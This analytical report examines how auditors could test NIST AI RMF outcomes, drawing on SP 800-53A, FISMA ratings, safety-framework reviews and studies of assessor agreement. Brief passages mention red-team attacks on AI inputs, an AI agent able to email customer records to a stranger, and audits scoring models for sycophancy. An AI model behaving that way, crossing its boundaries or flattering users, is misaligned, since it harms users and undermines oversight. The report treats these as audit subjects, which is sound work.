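NIST published the AI RMF without test procedures, but it has written them for information security. SP 800-53A, now in its fifth revision (NIST, 2022), contains a procedure for assessing each control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal computer systems. An assessor could apply the same method to an AI RMF outcome, but would have to write most of the test.

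### How SP 800-53A works

The previous edition, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, includes a worked example about backups. NIST first splits the backup control into seven determination statements, which are propositions that an assessor can mark one at a time. One is that the organisation has defined how often to back up its users' data, and another is that it backs up the data that often. NIST repeats both statements for system data and for documentation. The seventh is that the organisation protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the stored backups.

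The assessor then gathers evidence in up to three ways. Examining means reading or inspecting something, such as the backup logs. Interviewing means talking to people, such as the staff who run the backups. Testing means operating a mechanism or carrying out an activity under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. For each control, NIST lists records, people and mechanisms to choose from. The organisation decides how closely the assessor looks (depth) and at how many items (coverage), and each can be basic, focused or comprehensive.

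Finally, the assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the method for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. There, "other than satisfied" can also mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide, so the mark alone doesn't show whether a control failed or the assessor lacked evidence.

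Like the AI RMF, SP 800-53A leaves many limits to the organisation. It doesn't specify how often to make backups, and its procedure for managing user accounts begins with six values the organisation must define, such as how long an account may stay inactive before somebody disables it. But defining each value is a separate determination statement, so an organisation that hasn't set one fails that statement. The backup frequency must also be consistent with the organisation's recovery plan, so a hospital whose plan allows it to lose at most one day's data can't choose monthly backups. The AI RMF has no such check on a company's risk tolerance.

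Assessors who follow these procedures can still disagree. If an organisation promises daily backups and its logs show 361 in a year, NIST has no rule for the four missing days, so one assessor might accept them and another might not. Assessors also choose their own evidence, and Ross and Pillitteri state that there is no expected number of methods or items. NIST designed SP 800-53A to make assessments more consistent and repeatable, but that aim is not evidence that assessors reach consistent results.

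### MANAGE 2.4 as six determination statements

MANAGE 2.4 suits this treatment because it concerns something staff can do on demand. In NIST's wording, mechanisms must be "in place and applied", and responsibilities "assigned and understood", to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use.

Suppose a hospital group uses the patient-ranking tool from the earlier sections in 12 emergency departments, and an assessor reviews the past year. In the table below, italics mark additions to NIST's wording in the first column. Everything in the other two columns is an addition, because MANAGE 2.4 specifies no evidence, sample or pass rule.

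| Determine whether | Evidence and sample | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The group has defined, *in numbers and before the year began*, which results are inconsistent with intended use | Examine the dated policy and the tool's statement of purpose | The policy has a limit for underrated emergencies, such as 1% in any week |
| 2. Staff can disengage the tool *at any hour* | Test by unannounced drill in three departments chosen at random, one of them at night | The tool is out of use within 15 minutes in all three |
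| 3. *Nurses* can supersede the tool *with manual ranking* | Observe the first hour after each drill begins | Nurses rank every patient within ten minutes of arrival |
| 4. Staff applied the mechanism *every time* results crossed the limit | Examine the tool's raw logs for all 52 weeks, recalculate the error rate and compare each breach with shutdown records | Staff disengaged the tool within 24 hours of the end of each such week |
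| 5. The group assigned the decision to *a named person on every shift* | Examine rotas and system permissions for 30 shifts chosen at random | All 30 had a named person on duty with permission to disengage the tool |
| 6. *Those people* understand their responsibility | Interview ten of them, chosen at random, about one written scenario | At least nine recognise the breach and describe the right steps |

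Another choice is how to combine the results. Here the outcome counts as met only if all six statements are satisfied. NIST joins "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" with "or", so an assessor could reasonably accept any one of the three. The table requires two because switching off a triage tool without a replacement could harm patients.

Small decisions about evidence can change a test's result. In the fourth test, the assessor could start from the group's own list of incidents, which would be quicker than recalculating error rates from the logs. But the list would leave out any breach that staff hadn't noticed, so the assessor would miss it too.

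As with MANAGE 2.3, the same test has nothing to examine if no breach occurred. SP 800-53A has only two marks, so the assessor might have to record "other than satisfied" for lack of information, and a group whose tool worked well all year would get an unfavourable result. The assessor could add a "not tested" mark, or feed simulated errors into the monitoring system and see whether staff respond. The assessor would then have to decide whether a simulation counts as having "applied" the mechanism.

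The results also depend on sample size. If one shift in ten had nobody in charge of the decision, a random sample of 30 shifts would miss the gap about 4% of the time. If the gap affected one shift in 20, the sample would miss it 21% of the time. The fifth test is therefore good at finding large gaps and mediocre at finding small ones. The sixth test, which uses interviews, is less reliable. If 80% of several hundred shift leaders understand their responsibility, ten chosen at random would pass 38% of the time, and two assessors who each interviewed a different ten would reach opposite results 47% of the time. Clearer wording can't prevent that, but larger samples would help. Two assessors with the same ten interview records should nearly always agree.

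A pass would also show a patient or a buyer that staff could withdraw the tool quickly in three drills, and that they did so whenever its errors exceeded a stated limit. It wouldn't show that the limit was sensible, so the report would have to include the limit, as with any risk tolerance an organisation sets for itself.

An experienced auditor could probably write a test like this for most of the outcomes about records and processes. But another auditor would write a different one, perhaps with a one-hour shutdown and five interviews, and the same hospital group could pass one and fail the other. Detailed tests make audits comparable only if the auditors use the same ones.

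### Yearly ratings under the federal security law

US inspectors general, the independent watchdogs of federal agencies, share a test that covers the Cybersecurity Framework, another NIST document that lists outcomes under broad functions without test procedures. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security programme every year. For these evaluations, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the inspectors general's council, CIGIE, developed questions aligned with the framework's functions.

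CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes the questions in its *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). One is how far an agency uses a risk management strategy to support operational decisions. Inspectors answer on a five-level scale. For the hospital group's shutdown procedure, the scale would work roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | What it would mean for MANAGE 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
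| 1 | Ad hoc | Staff improvise when the tool goes wrong |
| 2 | Defined | A written shutdown procedure exists, but staff don't follow it consistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Staff follow it consistently, but nobody measures how well it works |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | The group measures how well shutdowns work and makes changes as a result |
| 5 | Optimised | The procedure is routine, and the group updates it regularly as threats and needs change |

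Inspectors average the answers in each area and use the averages to judge each function and the whole programme. OMB regards level 4 as effective, but an inspector may call a programme effective at a lower level if that suits the agency's risks. The scale gives more detail than a pass or fail, and it gives higher ratings to organisations that check their own work. But it describes how well an organisation runs a process, so one at level 4 could still have chosen a poor limit for its tool.

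GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) has the best evidence on how consistently inspectors reached their overall ratings. It lists results for 23 civilian agencies in fiscal year 2020, when the framework had five functions. These five agencies illustrate the problem.

| Agency | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Effective |
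| Treasury | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Justice | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Homeland Security | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Effective |

OMB had encouraged inspectors to rate a programme effective if at least three of the five functions reached level 4. Only four of the 23 agencies met that rule, but inspectors rated seven effective. Energy, Homeland Security and the Environmental Protection Agency were rated effective without meeting it. Treasury had the same scores as Energy, and Justice scored at least as high as the Environmental Protection Agency on every function, but inspectors rated neither Treasury nor Justice effective.

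These figures don't show how often two inspectors would agree about the same agency, because each inspector rated a different one. The inspectors for Energy and Treasury may have had good reasons for their ratings that whole-number scores don't show. But a member of Congress comparing the two overall ratings would conclude that Energy had the better programme, which the scores don't support. CIGIE (2024) later analysed four years of ratings, but it was looking for trends in agencies' performance.

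The scope of the evaluation also affected the results. Homeland Security rose from level 1 to level 4 on two functions in one year, after its evaluation stopped including the Coast Guard. The department's inspector general said the earlier ratings had suffered because the Coast Guard, which belongs to the department, had begun reporting to the Department of Defense instead.

GAO recommended clearer instructions for inspectors and a more precise overall scale than "effective" and "not effective". OMB initially rejected both recommendations but later accepted the first. GAO closed that one after OMB, in its 2025 guidance, encouraged a single method based on each agency's risk tolerance and the threats it faces. GAO expects this to make ratings more consistent, which seems optimistic because agencies have different tolerances and inspectors may still depart from level 4. The second recommendation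 remained open in August 2026, and OMB has told GAO that it doesn't plan to act on it.

### Three ways to assess a developer's promises

The same choice between controls and maturity levels arises with the safety frameworks of companies that build the most advanced AI models. In these documents, a company describes how it will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe three ways an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. They set aside whether the framework itself is adequate.

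| Approach | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the commitments as written | Cheap; outsiders can match each result to a published promise | Open to interpretation; gives the company less help in improving |
| Turn them into controls | Easier to follow; shows what to fix; can draw on existing standards and expertise | Costly; the controls may need changes before the next review and may be too rigid for new risks |
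| Turn them into a process maturity scale | Works for complex or undefined processes; encourages continuous improvement | Costly and burdensome; may favour process improvements over one-off fixes |

For a minimal review, Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the commitments as written. They suggest a light set of controls for a more ambitious review and a detailed set for a comprehensive one. They think a maturity scale probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company must define several levels when only one determines whether it complies.

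Their mock rubric for controls starts from the objective that a model's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe, remains accurate after release. An assessor answers yes or no to five controls:

- Two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- The company reviews its threat model every quarter.
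- The team meets about the safety case after each release.

Two assessors would probably agree on all five controls, but a company could pass all five with an inaccurate safety case, since none involves comparing it with how the model behaves. An assessor could add a sixth control that requires someone to pick several factual claims from the safety case each quarter and retest them. This would cost more, but it would address the objective directly.

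Their mock maturity scale, for a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of capability, has a similar gap. A company could meet level 3, which is often the target for such scales, with forecasts that were always wrong. Level 3 requires the company to make forecasts consistently and use them in management decisions. The company doesn't have to measure their accuracy until level 4, or make good forecasts until level 5.

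In both the control and the maturity approach, the company or a firm it hires writes the test before the review. The company can therefore make its controls easy to pass, much as it can when it sets its own risk tolerance. In SP 800-53, by contrast, NIST wrote the controls and left only certain values to the organisation.

### Published controls for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a catalogue of AI controls with audit steps for each. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers organisations that use AI services, platforms or applications. It came out in June 2026 and includes controls for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

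Some of its controls are easy to check. One requires independent assessments at least once a year, and two auditors are unlikely to disagree about whether that deadline was met. The auditor also confirms, among other things, that the people who manage the AI systems don't control the assessment. The steps for other controls rely on words such as "regularly" and "clearly defined", much as the AI RMF does. For the control on filtering malicious inputs, the auditor verifies that the organisation tests its systems by having people attack them, and that it acts on the findings. The steps don't specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed.

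The control on agents requires the organisation to establish security boundaries for them. Its five audit steps cover a usage policy, staff training, approval of tools, monitoring of their use and documents from suppliers. None requires the auditor to try to make an agent cross a boundary, so an organisation might pass even if its agent could email customer records to a stranger.

In its guideline for the control on baseline security requirements, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that AI security practices adhere to "regulatory and industry standards", and lists the NIST AI RMF among its examples. The auditor still needs a way to decide whether an organisation adheres to the AI RMF, which the guideline doesn't provide.

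In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper on Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adapted to a particular use. NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. If an overlay leaves a control unchanged, an assessor can use the existing SP 800-53A procedure, so only the adapted controls need new procedures. The overlays could help auditors test outcomes such as MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience. They would do little to help test fairness or whether a system works, because they are about security.

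### Box-ticking and ageing

A dislike of checklists needn't rule out test procedures for AI. NIST published hundreds of pages of procedures in SP 800-53A, even though it wrote there that assessments "are not about checklists". It evidently shares the common worry that organisations learn to pass fixed tests without becoming safer.

FISMA provides some evidence for the objection. Officials at six of the 24 agencies that GAO interviewed said the reviews focused too much on compliance and too little on effectiveness. An official at the Social Security Administration complained that the agency would fail the training requirement if a single employee missed the course, and would then have to spend money on its rating instead of on greater risks. But this is mainly an argument against requiring 100% completion. Requiring 95% overall, and 100% only for staff who run critical systems, would avoid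 most of the problem.

The government had set agencies ten numerical security targets, such as being able to detect unauthorised devices connecting to 95% of hardware. Between 2018 and 2020, the number of agencies that reported meeting at least seven targets rose from 12 to 20 out of 23, but the number that inspectors rated effective rose only from six to seven. Perhaps agencies concentrated on whatever the government counted. They may also have made real progress on the ten narrow targets while the rest of their programmes stayed weak.

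Officials at all 24 agencies told GAO that FISMA had improved their security, and those at 14 said it had done so to a great extent. They were, however, judging programmes they ran. Most of the inspectors general who responded thought the reviews balanced compliance and risk reasonably well. Two inspector general offices warned that moving away from compliance would make agencies harder to compare.

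Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can also become a box-ticking exercise when commitments are so vague that they cover a wide range of behaviour. A company can easily prepare a document for such a review, but it could hardly pass an unannounced drill without being able to switch its system off. The risk of box-ticking therefore depends less on whether a test is fixed than on whether passing it requires the ability the reader cares about.

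Tests also go out of date. An official at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that some FISMA metrics were nearly ten years old, and CISA officials agreed that new technology had made some less useful. According to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*, agencies and inspectors general told GAO in a later review that some metrics weren't useful. CISA's 2025 document included a plan to re-evaluate the metrics for fiscal year 2026, but Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) still used the set from April 2025. More than seven years separated the last two revisions of SP 800-53A, which is a long time in AI.

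Frequent changes also make it harder to track progress. Some inspectors general told GAO that stable metrics let them compare an agency's progress from year to year. Separating statements from values, as SP 800-53A does, would partly solve this problem. The hospital group could tighten its error limit from 1% to 0.5% without changing the statement that staff must disengage the tool when its error rate exceeds the limit. A larger change in the technology would require a new test. If the group replaced its tool with agents that also ordered scans and moved patients between wards, staff would have to stop actions already under way. A drill that checked only whether the ranking screen went blank would not test whether they could.

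## How often assessors agree

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which separate assessors judged the same file against the 72 subcategories, so the evidence on how often they would agree is indirect. It comes from people who rated code repositories, companies' public promises and chatbot answers.

The closest thing to a direct test is a scoring model whose creators expected its users to disagree. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns the subcategories into 60 statements, such as that a company regularly evaluates and documents bias. An evaluator rates each statement low, medium or high on three things: how much of the relevant subcategories the company covers, how robust its activities are, and how widely it seeks input. A rule then converts the three ratings into a score from 1 to 5. Small disagreements between evaluators often change the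 score. If low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three, totals run from 3 to 9, and the score changes at four of the six one-point steps between them.

Dotan and colleagues predicted "vast variations in evaluator behaviors", because evaluators may differ over what counts as evidence and how much it proves. They planned to record groups of people using the model, but they didn't measure agreement in the paper. IEEE-USA, an engineers' professional body, published a later edition as *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance* (2024). Dotan and colleagues call the subjectivity "a feature, not a bug", which is reasonable for a company studying its own weaknesses but less so for a customer comparing two suppliers. The model's statements also differ from NIST's in places, so even good agreement on them would be imperfect evidence about the subcategories. For example, the statement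 on bias includes "regularly", which NIST removed from MEASURE 2.11.

### Agreement by chance

The share of outcomes on which two assessors agree can be misleading. Suppose two assessors rate all 72 outcomes at one company, with these invented results.

| | Second assessor: met | Second assessor: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: met | 54 | 7 |
| First assessor: not met | 7 | 4 |

They agree on 58 outcomes, or 81%. But each of them marked 61 outcomes (85%) as met. Two people who never opened the file, and who each marked 85% of outcomes "met" at random, would agree 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

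kappa = (0.806 − 0.741) / (1 − 0.741) ≈ 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low kappa here reflects a real weakness, because the assessors often disagree about which outcomes failed. When one marks an outcome "not met", the other agrees only four times in 11.

Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common each answer is. If the same assessors had disagreed on the same number of outcomes at a worse company, where both marked 29 as met and 29 as not met, agreement would still be 81% but kappa would be 0.61. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged whether each of a set of model responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The kappas looked low, which the paper attributes to most responses being compliant.

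Some researchers therefore add a statistic that is less sensitive to a dominant answer, such as Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.74 for the invented table. Both 0.25 and 0.74 are correct, because the assessors seldom contradict each other but are bad at finding the same failures. To judge whether a "met" is trustworthy, a reader needs to see the whole table, so somebody has to keep it. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored suppliers' AI platforms from 1 to 10, but the researchers didn't keep each person's scores and so couldn't calculate agreement.

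### Thirty security ratings

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports every rating. Assessors rated how well open-source AI projects had implemented security controls, on a scale from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). They could consult only the files listed for each control, and a control with no evidence in those files got a zero. A second assessor independently rescored 15 controls in each of two projects, KServe and vLLM, using frozen copies of the code.

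The two assessors gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases (60.0%) and were within one level in 29 (96.7%). Kappa was 0.41 when all disagreements counted equally, 0.58 when they were weighted by their size, and 0.73 when they were weighted by the square of their size. By the usual labels, the first two values indicate "moderate" agreement and the third "substantial" agreement, although all three come from the same 30 pairs of ratings.

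The more generous figures suit a rough profile of a project. They are less useful to an auditor, because a pass mark always falls between two adjacent levels, so assessors who differ by only one level can disagree on a pass. The two assessors would have disagreed on seven of the 30 ratings if the pass mark were level 1, and on five if it were level 2. They would have disagreed on only one at level 3, mainly because both would have failed almost everything.

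The seven splits at level 1 are the most troubling because they concern whether the control existed at all. One assessor gave KServe's vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2. Huang and colleagues found that disagreements clustered where a document described a practice but no dedicated file showed it in operation. For example, a project's documentation may mention security scans that its automated build process doesn't require. The AI RMF's phrase "in place" has the same ambiguity, which remained even though the assessors had a written rubric and a fixed list of files.

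Huang and colleagues think such disagreements are unlikely to dominate their framework's final results, because nearly all are differences of only one level. But under their rules, an attack gets the highest feasibility rating if any core defence against it scores zero, so a dispute between 0 and 1 on such a defence can change the result.

With only 30 ratings, the true unweighted kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.67. The study still gives a rough idea of what to expect from the AI RMF. Its assessors had a narrower question, a more detailed rubric and a shorter list of evidence than anyone working from NIST's wording, and they agreed on pass or fail about 80% of the time at the two lower pass marks. In a comparison of frameworks, Huang and colleagues judge the AI RMF's dependence on the assessor to be "high", but they did not measure it.

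Agreement can be much higher. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people from academia and industry rated threats to the protocol. After two practice examples, they filled in 21 specific items for each threat, and a fixed rule converted their answers into a severity band, so they never chose a severity level themselves. Pairs of raters' ratings fell in the same band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the band derived from the original rater's answers.

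Broad bands may explain part of that result, since two raters can differ on several items and still end up in the same band. But the design seems a good way to get consistency, because each rater answers small questions and nobody has to decide how to combine the answers. It resembles the determination statements in SP 800-53A.

### Scoring companies on their promises

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 resemble the AI RMF in style, with broad phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to 16 companies. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Each had to give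 a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the pairs, or 75.6%.

This level of agreement is better than it looks next to the 81% in the invented example. In the final scores, companies received credit for about 53% of the indicators. If the scorers' first answers gave credit at roughly the same rate, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51.

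Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with uncertainty about how a commitment applied to a particular company and differences in how much detail companies published. They dealt with the wording by writing criteria. For instance, a company got credit for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. The scorers refined these criteria as disagreements came up, so the 75.6% doesn't measure how often a new pair would agree using the finished criteria. A new pair might agree more often, but the original pair belonged to one research team and had presumably talked about what the commitments meant, which two competing audit firms would not have done.

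Some indicators remained vague even with criteria. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Another team could just as reasonably have weighed both and given Meta a zero.

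The results also include a lot of agreement that is uninformative because the cases were easy to score. The commitment on watermarking had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because many of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, 780 scores in all. They report no agreement figure because no two researchers scored the same criterion independently. One researcher did the first scoring for three of the four subject areas and another did the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This kind of review catches mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen a colleague's score is likely to stay close to it.

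Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might differ, particularly between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%). Such differences could change the ranking, in which Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. If all criteria had equal weight, moving one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such changes would more than close a one-point gap. The actual weights vary, so closing the gap could take more or fewer changes.

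The study also assesses only whether a framework contains a commitment. A company can score well for capability thresholds that are too high to be useful, or for hiring auditors who lack the necessary expertise. The study doesn't check the documents against what companies do, so a company that does more than it publishes gets too low a score.

Other assessments ranked the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the written frameworks, whereas other assessments also considered things like safety research. This is a good explanation, so the gap isn't evidence of careless scoring. But the two "safety scores" for Meta could still mislead a reader who doesn't know that they measure different things.

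An earlier paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposed grading these documents from A to F on seven criteria, but cautioned that scores might be inconsistent and the six grades hard to tell apart. For example, a framework that "partially satisfies" a criterion gets a D, and one that "minimally satisfies" it gets an E. One method the paper suggests is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons at a workshop and may then change their grades. The final grades would probably be closer together than the first ones. But only the first ones would show how two audit firms working separately would compare, so any study of assessor agreement should record scores before the assessors talk.

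### Experts with different standards

Some evidence under the MEASURE function comes from people grading an AI system's output. A NIST pilot evaluation included a category for whether users could perceive an output as confident, persuasive or non-forthcoming. If such grades are unreliable, two assessors could agree perfectly about what a test report contains and still rely on a number that would have been different with another grader.

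*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among three psychiatrists. After training together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. They rated each answer on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm, using a five-point scale with a written description of every point.

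Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The ICC over all factors was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from the answers and the rest from the raters and measurement error. The individual factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. These values are all below 0.40, which the study's benchmarks class as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall ICC to 0.525, which counts as fair.

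Like kappa, the ICC falls when the things being rated are similar, which may explain some of the result. All the answers came from four widely used models, and the ratings typically lay only about half a point from the average of the three. But similarity among the answers can't explain the ratings on boundaries and disclaimers, the factor with the lowest ICC. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist rated 4.

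Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements come from coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve them.

This seems too pessimistic about boundaries for an auditor's purposes. A rubric could specify whether an answer needs an explicit reminder. All three psychiatrists could then apply the rule the same way, even if one thought it too strict. They would still disagree about what the rule should be, but somebody would settle that once and in public, so the rule would no longer depend on who graded the answer.

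Pessimism about agreement is more convincing for the severity of harm, because no single phrase makes an answer about suicide safe or dangerous. The psychiatrists' ratings varied most for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least for answers about ADHD. The first two are among the cases where a buyer would most want a dependable grade. Developers also have a reason to look for a lenient assessor, since the most lenient psychiatrist gave an average rating of 4.19 and the strictest gave 3.64.

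Agreement among the same judges also varies widely with the question. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judges scored the same transcripts from automated audits of AI models. The paper reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75 for how much a model showed a defined behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but between −0.04 and 0.15 for how realistic the test scenario was. Perhaps the scenarios were all about equally realistic, which would lower alpha, but "realistic" is also much vaguer than the behaviours. Many of the AI RMF's adjectives, such as "effective" and "appropriate", are similarly vague.

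### What inside access would change

The assessors in most of these studies were given the same evidence or searched the same public documents. Auditors inside a company choose what to look at, and their choices may matter more than their judgement. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assign maturity levels to 30 publicly available AI agents, based on their code and documentation. When the models saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the models saw.

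Judges from one family of models probably resemble each other more than two human auditors do, so 27 out of 30 likely makes the method look more reliable than it is. The fall to one half is more informative because the scoring rules were the same throughout. For 12 of the 30 agents, the method couldn't determine a level because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed.

Security auditors already have this problem. The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sends assessors into contractors' organisations. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (2026) examines what assessors think their role requires, and cites a survey on the need for standardised evidence sampling. Measuring how often assessors agree is a different task. It would require two teams to assess the same contractor separately, and few contractors would volunteer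 to pay for that.

Inside access could raise agreement on some outcomes. Huang's assessors couldn't tell whether a documented security scan took place, but an auditor could ask an engineer to show the last ten results. Eleven of the 16 companies in the White House study got no credit for protecting their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. An auditor with access could find out which of them had good protection but hadn't disclosed it. Some of the agreement in both studies came from scoring missing evidence as zero. In half of Huang's 18 exact matches, both assessors found nothing. An auditor who can ask for more evidence gets fewer of these easy matches, so the remaining matches are better evidence that assessors agree.

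Access could also lower agreement, because a company has far more internal records and staff than any team can examine. Two teams may reach opposite results only because they read different incident reports and interviewed different managers, as with the shift leaders in the hospital example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI companies, standardises the process but lets auditors choose their specific methods. That freedom helps an auditor follow up something suspicious, but it also makes two audits of the same company more likely to rely on different evidence.

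None of the studies can show which effect is larger. A single trial of the AI RMF with two teams inside one company would not give a precise answer either. If its results matched the invented table above, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.60, or from no better than guessing to fairly good agreement.

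## What profiles add to the outcomes

A profile, as NIST uses the term, adapts the outcomes to one kind of AI system or one industry, which would give assessors less to disagree about. In a profile for chatbots that give medical advice, "demonstrated to be safe" could become a list of dangerous answers to look for, a maximum acceptable rate of such answers and the number of conversations to test. The assessor would then have a scope, a threshold and a specification of the evidence. If a profile leaves out any of these, assessors can still disagree. No trial seems to have compared assessors' agreement with and without a profile, so the best available check is to read the published profiles and see what an assessor would still have to decide.

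### What NIST means by a profile

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* describes three types of profile. A use-case profile applies the framework to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing. A temporal profile describes an organisation's risk management either as it is now (a current profile) or as the organisation wants it to be (a target profile). A cross-sectoral profile covers an activity common to many industries, such as using large language models or buying AI from suppliers.

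In *Exactly What Is An AI RMF Profile?*, presented at a NIST workshop before the framework came out, Pascoe (2022) explained use-case and temporal profiles and invited outsiders to contribute their own. A profile can therefore come from NIST, a university, a trade group or the company that an auditor will later examine.

In an audit, a current profile would resemble the company's own evaluation, which the auditor checks for misstatements. A target profile could supply the criteria if it were specific enough. The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has users state whether the profile is current or target and describe the system, its expected conditions of use and what successful implementation would look like.

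NIST prescribes no template for profiles. Two banks that bought the same chatbot could each publish "an AI RMF profile", one with error rates for 40 types of question and the other with two pages of aims. NIST also bases use-case profiles on each organization's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources, so the banks could hold the chatbot to different standards.

### The Generative AI Profile

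NIST's main example of a profile is the cross-sectoral *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements that a system presents confidently |
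| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that models require |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse results for some groups, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, or emotional attachment to it |
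| Information integrity | Disinformation, and content that blurs fact and opinion |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Suppliers' data, models and software that nobody has vetted properly |

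The profile then suggests 212 actions for dealing with these risks, each tied to a subcategory. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action for GOVERN 1.3. The prefixes MP, MS and MG refer to the other three functions. Each action also has tags for the risks it addresses.

| Function | Subcategories with actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 15 of 19 | 58 |
| MAP | 9 of 18 | 39 |
| MEASURE | 16 of 22 | 72 |
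| MANAGE | 9 of 13 | 43 |
| Total | 49 of 72 | 212 |

The other 23 subcategories have no actions. NIST drew on a public working group that dealt with only four topics: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where content came from and how it has changed). About one action in six mentions provenance. NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later.

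Several of the missing outcomes matter a good deal to an auditor, including MAP 1.5 (setting risk tolerances), MEASURE 2.4 (monitoring a system in production), MANAGE 1.1 (deciding whether to proceed) and MANAGE 1.4 (documenting the risk that remains). Some of their content appears under other headings, such as the instruction in GV-1.3-006 to re-evaluate risk tolerances. But an assessor who worked through the profile one subcategory at a time would find nothing under MAP 1.5.

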